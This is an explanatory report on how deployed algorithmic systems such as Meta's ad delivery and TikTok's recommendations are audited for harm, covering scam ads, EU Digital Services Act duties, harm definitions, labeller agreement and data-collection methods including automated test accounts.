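# Auditing deployed AI systems for harm: how harmful outcomes are detected, measured, documented and reported

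## What is an audit of algorithmic harm, and who carries one out?

An audit of algorithmic harm is a planned examination of how an automated system affects people once it is in use. The auditor starts with a stated question or standard and produces evidence that others can check. The method comes from experiments on racial discrimination in housing and hiring, and researchers have since applied it to search engines, social media feeds, advertising and chatbots. Some auditors work for the company that runs the system and can read its internal records. Academics, journalists, regulators and campaign groups also carry out audits, but they mostly have to rely on what the system shows the public. European Union law now requires a yearly independent audit of the largest online platforms.

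### How a scam ad reaches its audience

On 11 March 2025 a former colleague alerted Martin Wolf, a columnist at the Financial Times, to an Instagram ad for a WhatsApp investment group that Wolf supposedly ran. He runs no such group, and the man in the ad was a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of him. Meta, which owns both services, took the ads down when the newspaper complained, but others replaced them. Wolf (2025) recounts in *Playing ‘whack-a-mole’ with Meta over my fraudulent avatars* that a colleague then went through Meta's Ad Library, the company's public archive of ads, and found more than 1,700 variants. Ten fake accounts had bought the ads, which had reached over 970,000 users in the EU.

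Wolf also joined a Meta programme that uses facial recognition to catch such imitations. By November the deepfakes had gone, and Wolf (2025), in *We have to be able to hold tech platforms accountable for fraud*, concluded that Meta can stop these ads when it is determined to. One man's experience is not quite enough to show this, since the scammers may have switched to impersonating other people. Ponsford (2025), in *Facebook allows scam ads stealing journalists’ identities to proliferate*, had already found similar ads using the CNN journalist Richard Quest and others, some of which came back after Meta removed them.

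Each of these ads went through the same process as an ad for shoes. The advertiser uploads a video or picture, names the page or chat that opens on a click, sets a budget and a bid, and describes an audience by age, location or interests. Meta's engineers describe a software suite called Advantage+ that automates the choice of audience, the budget, the placement and even the making of the ad. Because software can choose the audience, a fraudster doesn't need to know who is likely to fall for the offer. More than a million advertisers used Meta's generative AI tools to create over 15 million ads in one month.

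According to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, the company then reviews the ad. The review starts automatically before the ad runs and usually takes less than 24 hours. Mainly automated tools, with some human reviewers, check the images, text, targeting and landing page (the web page behind the ad) against Meta's rules. Meta acknowledges that the process may miss violations, and it can review an ad again once it is live. Wolf's impostors evidently got through, though no public record shows how.

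Meta also scores the advertiser, according to internal company documents that Jeff Horwitz of the news agency Reuters described in November 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the investigation. Before the auction, automated systems estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. Meta bans the advertiser only if the estimate reaches 95%. Below that threshold, a suspected scammer may keep advertising but has to pay more to win, which Meta calls "penalty bids".

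The last step is to match ads with people. Each time a space opens on someone's screen, a retrieval model cuts tens of millions of candidate ads to a few thousand, and larger models rank those. According to Instagram's help pages, the final score combines the advertiser's bid, the estimated probability that this user will take the action the advertiser wants, and a rating of the ad's quality. The ad with the highest total wins the space. In Meta's *Bidding overview* for developers, the bid and the probability together produce an "effective bid".

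A simplified example, with invented numbers and the quality rating left out, shows how a penalty on a scam ad can affect who sees it. A scammer offers $30 for each person who joins a chat group, and the effective bid is that offer multiplied by the probability of joining. The bid is 3 cents for a wary user with a one in a thousand chance of joining, and 30 cents for a user who has clicked on similar offers before and has a one in a hundred chance. A shoe shop that bids 10 cents for each user outbids the scammer for the wary user but not for the receptive one. If a penalty halves the scammer's effective bid, the scam ad still wins the receptive user, at 15 cents against 10. On these assumptions, a penalty first removes the ad from the people least likely to respond to it, which makes it a poor way to protect those most at risk. It may still reduce the total amount of fraud. Meta's spokesman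 Andy Stone told Reuters that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

The probabilities come from past behaviour. Meta (2026) says that GEM, the central model behind its ad recommendations, is trained on ad content and records of users' activity, and that its tasks include predicting clicks and purchases. A click on a scam ad becomes evidence of interest, and Horwitz found in Meta's own documents that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* describes a similar ranking, which combines what the advertiser will pay with a quality score.

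### What makes an examination an audit

Someone can use AI to make a scam ad, and the platform can use AI to review the ad, score its buyer, and choose its viewers through retrieval and ranking. Testing any one of these models would not show how many people see the ad. This is the main reason to audit the deployed system, meaning the models together with the interface, the rules and the people who operate them. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik et al., 2026) defines an audit, as is common in the field, as a systematic assessment of the negative effects that an algorithmic system may have on people's rights and interests, which also identifies the features or situations that produce those effects.

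Audits are easily confused with benchmarks, red-team exercises and risk assessments. A benchmark runs a model on a fixed set of test cases. It might show that a classifier recognises nine in ten of the deepfakes in a labelled collection, but that rate may not hold for the videos scammers use. In a red-team exercise, people try to make a system fail, for instance by slipping a deepfake past review. One success proves that a weakness exists but doesn't show how often anyone exploits it. Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025), in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*, observe that work of these kinds often studies the model itself in a controlled setting, whereas they are concerned with models built into a service. A risk assessment is a judgement, usually made by the company, about what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would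 be. An auditor may use all three as evidence, or check whether they were done properly.

An audit's findings depend on the standard it applies as well as on the evidence. In autumn 2024, police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at the country's users. Meta's staff judged that 23% of them broke the company's rules. The rest, which included offers of fake concert tickets, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to an internal presentation. An auditor who used the company's policy as the standard would not have counted about three quarters of what the police called scams.

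An audit's findings also depend on whether the auditor counts harmful content, exposure to it or harm suffered. Public argument about scam ads often confuses these quantities. Stone was counting content when he said that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. That number can rise because the company catches more or because scammers submit more. Meta's internal estimate that its users see 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day measures exposure. It must count showings, so it includes the same ad and the same person many times. Harm suffered is what happens to people afterwards, such as losing their savings. In May 2025 Meta's own safety staff estimated that its platforms had been involved in a third of successful American scams, and a British regulator connected those platforms with 54% of payment-related scam losses in 2023.

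These numbers need not move together. A platform could halve the number of times scam ads are shown and leave losses almost unchanged if the remaining ads went to the most susceptible people. Some of the harm on a platform also doesn't come from ads. One of the victims in Horwitz's report, a former Canadian army officer, lost C$40,000 after criminals took over a friend's Facebook account and used it to promote a cryptocurrency investment. Even a perfect audit of advertising would have missed his case. Stone's other figure, a 58% fall in user reports of scam ads over 18 months, is harder to interpret because it depends on how many people still report them.

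### From housing tests to platforms

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), the paper that gave the field its name, opens with the case of SABRE, a reservation system that American Airlines ran and travel agents relied on. In the 1970s the airline's staff arranged the display so that its own flights tended to come first, a practice they called "screen science". The airline's president defended it before Congress, and in 1984 US regulators required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues then ask how the public could examine algorithms whose owners disclose nothing.

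Algorithm audits draw on the audit study, a social-science experiment that economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a well-known later version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés that differ in the name at the top, "Emily" on some and "Lakisha" on others. The researchers assign the names at random, so a consistent gap in replies must come from the name. The employers do not know that they are in an experiment, which breaks the usual rule of informed consent, but researchers have defended this by citing the importance of what they learn. Researchers have since looked for similar discrimination in automated systems. Teaching slides from Penn HCI, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, cite Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that Google ads were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest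 record beside Black-sounding names than beside white-sounding ones.

The method needed some changes for platforms. A housing study estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, but an algorithm audit usually examines one company. Sandvig and colleagues therefore expected it to resemble investigative reporting and to meet organised opposition, "particularly so from the guilty". They also doubted that publishing the code would reveal much, because programmers don't write explicit instructions to discriminate and the harmful behaviour may arise only when the code processes particular data. An auditor therefore has to supply inputs and observe the outputs. Several of the five designs they sketched do this, using methods such as invented accounts or recruited users.

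Early work on algorithm audits covered more than discrimination, including, for example, whether a service might recommend whatever earned it the most money. Bandy's systematic review, *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), found auditors looking for four kinds of problem, as listed in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025): discrimination, distortion (of the information people get), exploitation (of their data or of other people's work) and misjudgement (wrong predictions or classifications). A scam ad fits none of these neatly, because the review system misjudges it but the delivery system then works as designed and shows it to the people most likely to respond.

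The audit of TikTok by Solarova and colleagues applies the logic of résumé audits to recommended videos. They created three pairs of accounts, each with a simulated minor and a simulated adult who shared the same interests, ran them for ten days and classified 7,095 recommended videos. EU law forbids platforms to target ads at minors by profiling them, and the auditors found no sign that TikTok did this with the ads it sold. However, commercial videos for which someone other than TikTok had been paid followed the minors' interests closely, and the law does not count these as advertisements. The study used few accounts and measured what minors would see, not whether any child bought something or was injured. Still, it found a gap that a check of formal compliance would have missed.

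### Who audits, and what they want to know

Writers on auditing commonly classify auditors by their independence from the company. In a first-party audit, the company examines itself, typically to learn where its controls fail and what better ones would cost. Meta's internal estimate that scams and other banned ads would bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue fits this description, though Meta may not have called it an audit. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the estimate was meant to validate planned spending on enforcement. He called the figure "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it included many legitimate ads.

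In a second-party audit, a company hires someone to answer questions it has chosen. The findings can still be unwelcome. For example, a consultant Meta hired to study its Chinese advertising business warned that Meta's conduct and policies were fostering systemic corruption in that market. But the company decides what happens to the report, and the public learned of this one because Reuters saw the documents.

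Third-party auditors are independent of the company. Academics and journalists in this group generally want to know whether a harm is happening and whether the company's public account of it is true. Wolf's Financial Times colleague, who searched the Ad Library for his face, was doing a small audit of this kind. Compliance auditors ask the narrower question of whether the company has met its legal duties.

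An auditor's independence is separate from their access. Panigutti and colleagues count compliance auditors under EU law as third parties, although the platform pays them and must give them access to its systems. In practice, it is often more useful to distinguish inside auditors, who are staff or hired firms with access to internal records, from outside auditors, who have no routine access to those records. For example, an inside auditor can look up the fraud score that an advertiser received, while an outside auditor can see only the ad, if it is still available.

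### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) helps both groups. Its heaviest duties fall on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates these services based on their size, and designation is not a finding of wrongdoing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining VLOP*). A designated service must assess the systemic risks that arise from its design and algorithms, including those that select ads (Article 34), reduce those risks (Article 35), and submit to an independent audit every year (Article 37). It must also keep a public ad library (Article 39) and open certain data to researchers (Article 40). In August 2026 the Commission designated Reddit, Roblox and, as a search engine, ChatGPT, which have until the end of December to comply (The Brussels Times, 2026, *Stricter EU oversight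 targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers*). It had designated WhatsApp in January, but only for its broadcasting feature, Channels (Lacourt, 2026, *European Commission designates Whatsapp as a VLOP under the DSA*). Private messages are not covered, although scammers like those who used Wolf's name usually take the money in a private chat. The law has already made the ads themselves easier to measure. Wolf could give a figure of 970,000 users in the EU because EU rules oblige platforms to publish one, but he had to guess for the rest of the world.

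## How is a suspected harm turned into something measurable?

Auditors need to define the terms of a complaint before they collect any data. For example, a newspaper, charity or regulator might receive a complaint that a platform exposes older people to investment scams. Nobody can test this claim without first deciding which parts of the platform are involved, who counts as old, what makes an investment offer a scam and how much exposure is too much. Two auditors who answered these questions differently could reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

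### Writing the risk scenario

*Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) begins with a risk scenario, a short description of a hypothetical harm that an auditor could check for. The scenario names the affected party, the characteristics that make them vulnerable, the harm, the platform's involvement and the wider effect on society. In the paper's example, TikTok's main feed shows an excessive number of self-harm videos to someone in their early twenties who is going through a personal crisis. This may worsen a mental health crisis among young adults.

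For the scam complaint, the affected party might be an individual user aged 65 or over with savings to invest. The harm is repeated exposure to ads for fraudulent investments. The platform contributes because its ad review lets these ads pass and its delivery system chooses who sees them. The wider effect might be that older people stop trusting legitimate financial services online. Auditors could establish the exposure from ad records, but they would need surveys or other research outside the platform to establish the loss of trust.

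One complaint usually suggests more scenarios than auditors can test. Some auditors rank risks by multiplying probability by severity, but Meßmer and Degeling think that scoring a human rights violation numerically is too subjective. They sort scenarios into high and normal priority, considering how many people are affected, whether the harm is reversible, what remedies exist and what the platform already does about it. Lost retirement savings would probably rank high, since the victims have little time to earn the money back.

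A taxonomy of harms can help an auditor find scenarios that the complaint leaves out. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) distinguishes five types: representational (stereotyped portrayals of a group), allocative (unfair distribution of resources), quality-of-service (a system that works worse for some people), interpersonal (damage to relations between people) and social system harms (wider inequality and instability). An auditor considering quality of service might ask whether ad review catches fewer scams in some languages, which a complaint about age would not mention.

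The DSA's list of systemic risks can serve the same purpose. It covers illegal content; fundamental rights; democratic processes and public security; and a last group that includes public health, minors and mental well-being. The scam complaint belongs under illegal content, but it also raises a rights question if older people get worse treatment because of their age. Counting scam ads would address the illegal content, while the rights question requires comparing age groups. Neither list can settle whether a particular ad is a scam, how many scam ads are too many, or whether the illegal content matters more than the rights question.

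### Choosing what to count and compare

*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023) is the closest published study to this complaint. For three months, a browser extension recorded the ads in the Facebook feeds of 132 active participants in the United States. The system boundary was therefore paid ads in the desktop feed, which excluded ads on phones and scams in private messages or ordinary posts.

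The affected group needs to be defined just as precisely. "Older" in this study meant Generation X or older, which included people in their early forties. That may be reasonable for a panel with only 44 such members, but a charity for pensioners couldn't assume that the results describe the people it serves.

The unit of analysis could be the ad, the impression or the person. Ali and colleagues collected 88,509 different ads, which their participants saw 165,556 times. If the complaint is about exposure, the auditor should count impressions and add them up for each person. The outcome might be the number of scam impressions per person or their share of all the ads that person saw, and these can give different answers. If an older user sees 500 ads a week, 10 of them scams, and a younger user sees 250, 5 of them scams, the share is 2% for both, but the older user sees twice as many scams.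 The number of scam impressions is the better measure of how much danger someone faces, while the share, which Ali and colleagues used, is better for finding out whether the platform gives different people a different mix of ads.

If older users do turn out to have a higher share, advertisers may have asked for older viewers, the delivery system may have selected them, or older people may have clicked on more such ads in the past. Ali and colleagues tested the first explanation by examining ads whose buyers had made every adult in the country eligible. These made up 22% of the ads they classed as problematic, and differences between demographic groups persisted among them, so the advertisers' choice of audience can't be the whole explanation. But the comparison does not separate the delivery system from users' own behaviour, since the system learns from their clicks. To isolate the effect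 of stated age, an auditor would need test accounts that are alike in everything else.

### Matching the study to the claim

Panigutti and colleagues sort audits by purpose into four study designs. Applied to the scam complaint, they would look like this:

| Study design | What the auditor does | What the result can support | Is a causal comparison needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-uncovering | Gathers victims' accounts and screenshots, then looks for similar cases | The harm occurs | No |
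| Reverse-engineering | Changes one feature of a test account, such as its age, and records the ads | This feature affects which ads appear | Yes |
| Interface-design | Examines how older users see the ad, its label and the reporting button | The design may make harm more likely | Only to prove an effect on behaviour |
| Risk-measuring | Measures scam exposure among older and younger users | The size of the exposure or the system's contribution to it | Only for the system's contribution |

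Risk-uncovering studies often start by accident. Users of the hotel site Booking.com noticed that it seemed to inflate low review scores, tested this by submitting different scores, and changed how they wrote reviews to warn others. Martin Wolf also discovered a deepfake of himself by accident. Such cases can prove that something happens, but not how often, because people report only what they notice.

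In a reverse-engineering study of TikTok, Boeker and Urman ran pairs of matching accounts and found that following a creator influenced recommendations more than the other actions they tested. Later auditors can learn from a result like this which features they must hold constant. It doesn't establish harm, since a system could respond strongly to a user's age without showing anyone a scam.

Interface-design studies rely mainly on expert judgement and interviews with users. For example, Meßmer and Degeling observed in 2023 that TikTok had put its option to report content under the "share" button, where people might not look for it. To show that this placement reduced the number of reports, researchers would have to compare it with another layout.

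A study that measures risk can be observational, using records of what the system did, or experimental. Hussein and colleagues ran an experiment on YouTube in which automated accounts watched videos with a known stance on conspiracy theories, and people labelled the videos that YouTube then recommended.

Harpenau and colleagues, in a working paper for the German research institute WIK, set out a longer process for both company staff and outsiders. The auditor first chooses a system and a risk, then decides whether the finding must be causal and whether the platform's help is available or necessary. The next step is to choose a general approach, which can be observational, input-output (feeding something into the system and studying what comes out), user-centred or based on documents. The auditor then chooses metrics and a way to collect data, and plans for legal, ethical and practical obstacles.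 Finally, the auditor analyses the data, checks the robustness of the analysis and writes a report.

The main advance over Meßmer and Degeling is asking the questions about causality and access early. Meßmer and Degeling's auditors list possible measurements and rank them by how much of the scenario each would detect and how difficult it would be. Harpenau and colleagues found that causality and access can rule out whole classes of measurement at the start. In the studies of content moderation they reviewed, researchers reached causal conclusions only by feeding material into a system. Nearly all of these researchers had the platform's help or used a model that was public or their own, because uploading harmful content to a live platform could hurt real users. The exception was a test of the streaming service Twitch, where the researchers could close their stream to everyone else.

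An auditor of scam ads would face the same obstacle. Running an ad for a fake investment to see whether it reaches older people could draw in real victims. Running one for a genuine savings product would be safer, but would show only how the platform delivers financial ads in general.

Harpenau and colleagues also cover more than some earlier frameworks. Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence (2023) gives detailed decision points but only for companies auditing themselves, and Metaxa and colleagues (2021) concentrate on search engines. The evidence behind the WIK model is limited, however. It comes mainly from content moderation and from platforms that favour their own products, with advertising only as a supplementary check, and the document-based approach is not based on any study from either of those two main fields.

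### Deciding what counts as a scam

The number of ads an audit counts depends on whether auditors look for ads that are "problematic", "against policy", "fraudulent" or "illegal". Ali and colleagues labelled about 30,000 ads after setting aside recruitment ads for research studies. They called four categories problematic because participants disliked them more often than ordinary ads: deceptive ads, potentially prohibited ads, clickbait, and ads on sensitive subjects such as loans, gambling or weight loss. At most about 4,000 ads, or 13%, fell into these categories (some ads had more than one label). Only 542 ads, or 1.8%, were deceptive.

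Just 253 ads were "potentially prohibited", a cautious label because only Facebook can enforce its rules. This count doesn't cover every policy violation, since Facebook also forbids many kinds of deception. Policy violations also don't always cost people money. *Beyond Metadata* (2025) labelled YouTube videos using criteria from the site's own policies and noted that many of the "scams" caused no direct financial loss.

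"Fraudulent" is harder to apply because it implies an intention to deceive, which an ad rarely reveals. *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (2026) suggests how much labellers could disagree about intent. Those who had to identify the intent behind tweets agreed much less than those who used simpler categories (0.31 against 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Often several intentions were plausible at once. Whether an ad is "illegal" depends on the country and sometimes on a ruling by a court or regulator. An unlicensed investment offer may be illegal even if the seller sincerely believes in it, and a tobacco ad can break Facebook's rules without deceiving anyone.

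"Deceptive" is probably the most workable word for the scam complaint, if the auditor defines it in writing. A rule might count an ad if it invites people to invest and also impersonates a person or company, guarantees a return, or promotes a firm on a regulator's warning list. Labellers can check these without guessing at motives, but they need to look beyond the ad. Ali and colleagues told their labellers to visit the advertiser's web page and Facebook page and to read customer reviews. They avoided machine learning because they thought it could not investigate this way.

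### Checking the labels

Even with written criteria, two careful people will disagree about some ads. Auditors therefore have at least two people label the same items independently and measure how much they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading when scams are rare, since two people who call almost everything harmless will agree almost all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the raw agreement, then dividing the result by the largest possible improvement on chance.

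Suppose two people label 1,000 ads. Each marks 20 as scams, but only 5 ads are on both lists. They agree on these 5 and on the 965 that neither marked, so their raw agreement is 97%. If each had marked 20 ads at random, they would have agreed on about 96% on average (0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608). Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, is therefore (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.23. If each had marked 500 ads and they had still disagreed on 30, kappa would have been 0.94.

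In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers label each tweet for scams. Raw agreement exceeded 97%, but a version of kappa for more than two labellers averaged only 0.25 across eight languages. The researchers attributed the low kappa to scams being both rare and hard to recognise.

Low agreement between labellers distorts a count more than a comparison. In the invented example, an auditor could report 5 scams by counting only the ads that both people marked, or 35 by counting every ad that either marked. Tonneau and colleagues tested whether Twitter removed scams more often than ordinary tweets. They repeated the analysis with scams defined as tweets that one, two or all three labellers had marked, and the difference stayed large each time. An audit comparing age groups could also repeat its analysis under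 different definitions, but the comparison would still be biased if labellers made more mistakes with the ads that older people see.

Agreement between labellers can improve with practice. The *Beyond Metadata* team needed nine rounds, covering 115 videos, to pass 0.8 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. For *CHASM* (2026), a collection of covert ads from Chinese social media, the researchers split the judgement into stages, starting with whether a post concerned a product or service. They also hid test questions with known answers among the real ones. Accuracy on the test questions rose from 78% with a single labeller to 94%, for less than half the effort of having three people label everything.

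Known answers matter because labellers can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) had people relabel existing collections of scam videos without seeing the earlier labels, and corrected 124 labels as a result. Most of the errors involved videos that warned about scams or investigated them. The same caution applies to AI labellers. In *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud* (2026), a language model agreed with people about manipulation in victims' reports (kappa of 0.69) as well as the people agreed with each other (0.68). The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for a human reader of such reports, but not for someone who checks whether an investment firm exists.

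Some ads will remain unclear, and labelling them all "scam" or "not scam" would hide the uncertainty. In *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026), labellers sorted scam reports by type, using "other" when no category fitted and "need review" when a report contained too little information. A third person settled disagreements. Ali and colleagues left 122 ads uncategorised, often because they suspected deception but could not verify it. If all 122 were deceptive, their count of deceptive ads would rise from 542 to 664, so an auditor should report the unclear cases alongside the total.

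### Setting the decision rule

The auditor should also decide in advance what result would confirm the complaint. Otherwise they may try one metric after another until something looks alarming. Harpenau and colleagues add that in a very large dataset even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The auditor should therefore specify the smallest difference that matters. For instance, they might confirm the complaint only if scams make up at least one and a half times as large a share of ads for people over 65 as for people aged 30 to 50. If the whole 95% confidence interval for this ratio lies above 1.5, the data support the complaint, and if it all lies below, they do not. An interval that includes 1.5 is inconclusive. The choice of 1.5 is a value judgement, and a charity and a platform might well choose different figures.

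An audit must be able to return an inconclusive result, as a study by Tonneau and colleagues shows. They tested whether Twitter removed violent hate speech more readily than other hate speech, but their random samples in eight languages contained only 60 violent hateful tweets. They found no clear difference and said they had too few cases to rule one out.

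## How can an outsider observe what a system does?

Once auditors have settled their question and decision rule, they need data. Outside auditors without access to a platform's internal records can collect what the platform makes available, record what real people see, or create their own accounts and watch how the system treats those accounts. The table compares seven common methods and draws largely on the review by Harpenau and colleagues.

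| Method | What it reveals | Typical bias | Main cost | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping | Content visible at one moment | Misses personalised content | Code that needs frequent repair | What a particular user sees |
| Programming interface | Many posts or ads, with their details | Omits what the platform withholds or has deleted | Little labour, but sometimes restricted access | That the data match what users saw |
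| Advertiser tools | Targeting options, and who received the auditor's own ads | Relies on the platform's statistics | Ad spending | How many scams other advertisers run |
| Test accounts | How the system responds to one changed feature | New accounts with artificial behaviour | Programming, equipment and supervision | How many real people see something |
| Recruited users | What members of a group actually see | Volunteers may differ from other users | Recruitment, software and privacy protection | Which feature of a user caused a difference |
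| Data donation | Long histories of real use | Volunteers again, and gaps in the company's files | Recruitment and privacy protection | What the company left out of the files |
| Surveys | Experiences and losses, including those off the platform | Faulty memory and embarrassment | A representative sample | How the algorithm works |

### Collecting what the platform makes available

A scraper is a program that opens web pages and copies their contents. An auditor could use one to save every ad that appears beside a search for "safe investment". Most scrapers don't behave like users, so they reveal little about a personalised feed. They also break easily when a page's structure changes. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) reports that TikTok changed the structure of its web pages a few times during the study, and that the structure differed between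 countries. Many platforms forbid scraping, which can create legal risks for researchers.

An application programming interface (API) lets the auditor's program request data directly, such as every public post that contains a certain phrase. This takes less work, but the auditor has to trust that the data matches what users saw. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) tested this by comparing what test accounts saw on TikTok around the 2024 US election and on Instagram around the 2025 German election with what the companies' research APIs returned between March and June 2025. Posts that users had deleted or moderators had removed between the recording and the query counted as missing. This delay would matter a great deal in an audit of scams, because the posts a platform eventually removes are the ones the auditor is looking for. A late request could therefore make a feed look safer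 than it was. Public ad libraries, which auditors can search by hand or through an API, also have gaps.

Auditors can also use the tools that show advertisers how large an audience is and who received their ads. In a "paired ads" audit, they run two ads at the same time for the same audience and vary only the content. If one job ad reaches mostly men and the other mostly women, the auditors' targeting can't explain the difference. In one audit discussed in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025), the researchers advertised only real jobs to limit harm to the Facebook users who saw the ads.

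### Recording real users

Researchers measure exposure to scams with panels of people who install a browser extension, like the one Ali and colleagues gave their participants, because it records the feeds people really use. Phone apps are harder to record because they don't run these extensions, so the auditor needs screenshots or has to intercept the data travelling between the app and the company. All these panels consist of people who agreed to be watched, who may be warier than the people who fall for scams.

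In a data donation, users ask a company for a copy of their own records, as EU data protection law entitles them to, and pass the files to researchers. *AutoLike* (2025) cites a study in which 347 TikTok users donated their data. The files showed how often people pressed "like" and how much of each video they watched, which researchers could not have learned from accounts they invented.

The files may be incomplete, though. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025) tested them by having automated accounts browse Instagram, TikTok and YouTube and comparing the companies' files with its own log of the browsing. Mosnar and colleagues made a similar check on TikTok and found that the watch histories matched almost exactly, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary accounts that people used only through the website, while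 actions in the phone app appeared as expected. An auditor of scam ads should therefore first check whether the files list the ads a person saw.

Surveys can record events that happen away from the platform, such as a bank transfer after a private chat, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Victims may be too ashamed to report a loss, and someone who never recognised a scam can't report having seen it.

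### What test accounts can isolate

Test accounts can separate the effect of a user's age from the effect of their clicks, which a panel of real users can't easily do. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, define the effect of a visible feature in a way that, for age, comes to:

E[Y | age 55, π] − E[Y | age 25, π]

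Here Y is the outcome, such as the share of scams among the ads an account sees, E is the average Y the auditor would expect, and π is the rule for how an account responds to each item. Since both groups of accounts follow the same rule, a difference between their averages must come from the stated age. Older and younger real users follow different rules, so subtracting their averages mixes the effects of age and behaviour.

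Two accounts that follow the same rule can still act differently. Once the platform shows them different videos, they will click on different things, and the platform will respond to those clicks too. The measured effect of age therefore includes the first difference in videos and all the differences that follow from it.

Auditors also need several copies of each account, because feeds vary by chance. For *From Scroll to Sale* (Sabri, Mai and colleagues, 2026), researchers ran 56 accounts in TikTok's phone app and created each one in duplicate. Ads made up 26.0% of the videos shown to one account for a 26-year-old "Jacob" and 20.2% of those shown to its duplicate, although both accounts only scrolled. An auditor who had given the two accounts different ages might have mistaken this gap for discrimination.

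The proportion of ads also depends on what the accounts do. In the same study, ads made up 26% of videos for accounts that only scrolled, 31% for those that also liked videos and 35% for those that shared them. Commenting made almost no difference. Recording a feed can also change it. The *AutoLike* program started to share each TikTok video to get its identification number. Sabri and colleagues took screenshots instead, because TikTok might treat sharing as a sign of interest.

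Unlike test accounts, real users have years of history, a mixture of interests and their own reasons for clicking, and they can lose money. An auditor needs a sample of real users to estimate how common a harm is.

Test accounts are also laborious to run and easy to lose. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months over five months repeating earlier audits of TikTok. TikTok banned five of their accounts during the audit and 15 afterwards, and in Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the audit could not go ahead. Pecher, Bindas and colleagues rented 100 residential internet addresses for *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) so that their accounts would look as if they belonged to American households.

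The repeated audits also produced different results. Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video for longer influenced recommendations more than following its creator, the reverse of Boeker and Urman's result. TikTok may have changed its algorithm in the intervening three years. Or the system may have ignored follows made through the website, as the missing follows in TikTok's files suggest. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) introduced a way to run test accounts in the phone app, which avoids this problem.

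### Making test accounts more realistic

Earlier test accounts usually followed fixed scripts, such as liking every video with a certain hashtag. For their second experiment, Sabri and colleagues based their accounts' mix of interactions on donated data: 93% likes, 5% comments and 2% shares. The accounts still interacted with a random tenth of what they saw, so they did not reproduce users' preferences for particular content. Ads made up 34.5% of the videos shown to accounts with a stated age of 26 and 28.4% for those with a stated age of 46, but the study did not count scams.

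Morosini and colleagues gave their accounts preferences by having a language model, GPT-4o, decide how each account responded to posts on X. Each account had a persona with an age, gender, location, race, education and political outlook, which the researchers drew from US census and survey data. The model read each post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The researchers planned to use 1,120 accounts in the weeks after the 2024 US election, 80 for each of 14 personas. Within each persona, they varied the age, gender or location that X could see or infer, but kept the model's instructions the same.

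Averaged over all personas, these changes had little effect, and no result was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were statistically significant, some of them in opposite directions. Chance alone would produce about 13. An average over all users could hide unequal treatment of a particular group. The researchers call this part of their work exploratory because they had 20 accounts per persona and condition.

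A language model's mistakes affect some comparisons more than others. If GPT-4o likes more angry posts than a person would, it does so for accounts of every stated age, so much of the error should cancel out when auditors compare age groups. The study's other main result is that the share of toxic posts was 39% higher in X's algorithmic feed than in its chronological one. The error doesn't cancel out in that comparison, because GPT-4o's choices helped shape the algorithmic feed.

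KInIT, the Slovak research institute where Mosnar and Solarova work, has developed a more general approach called model-based auditing, which it describes in *Audit scenario co-creation methods* (2026). A model of social media use supplies a realistic population of users and realistic habits, such as how long people browse and how often they like a video. These form a plan, which software translates into instructions for a particular platform. During the audit, an "interaction predictor" determines what each account should do with each video. Afterwards, the auditors delete the accounts and undo their likes where they can. Because the plan doesn't specify particular videos, auditors can repeat it later or on another platform.

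So far, automated audit accounts have behaved less like real users than planned. In the audit by Pecher and colleagues, a language model judged whether each video matched an account's assigned topic and stance. The 68 accounts watched, liked and bookmarked every match and skipped everything else within a second or two, which few people would do so consistently.

### TikTok's advertising to minors

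Solarova and colleagues used the same kind of predictor in their December 2025 audit of TikTok. They created four pairs of accounts, one pair for each of four interests: beauty, fitness, gaming and politics. In each pair, one account posed as a 16- or 17-year-old and the other as a 20- or 21-year-old of the same gender. All eight used TikTok's website through German IP addresses, and the study covered no other country. The date of birth given for each account was the only direct sign of the user's age.

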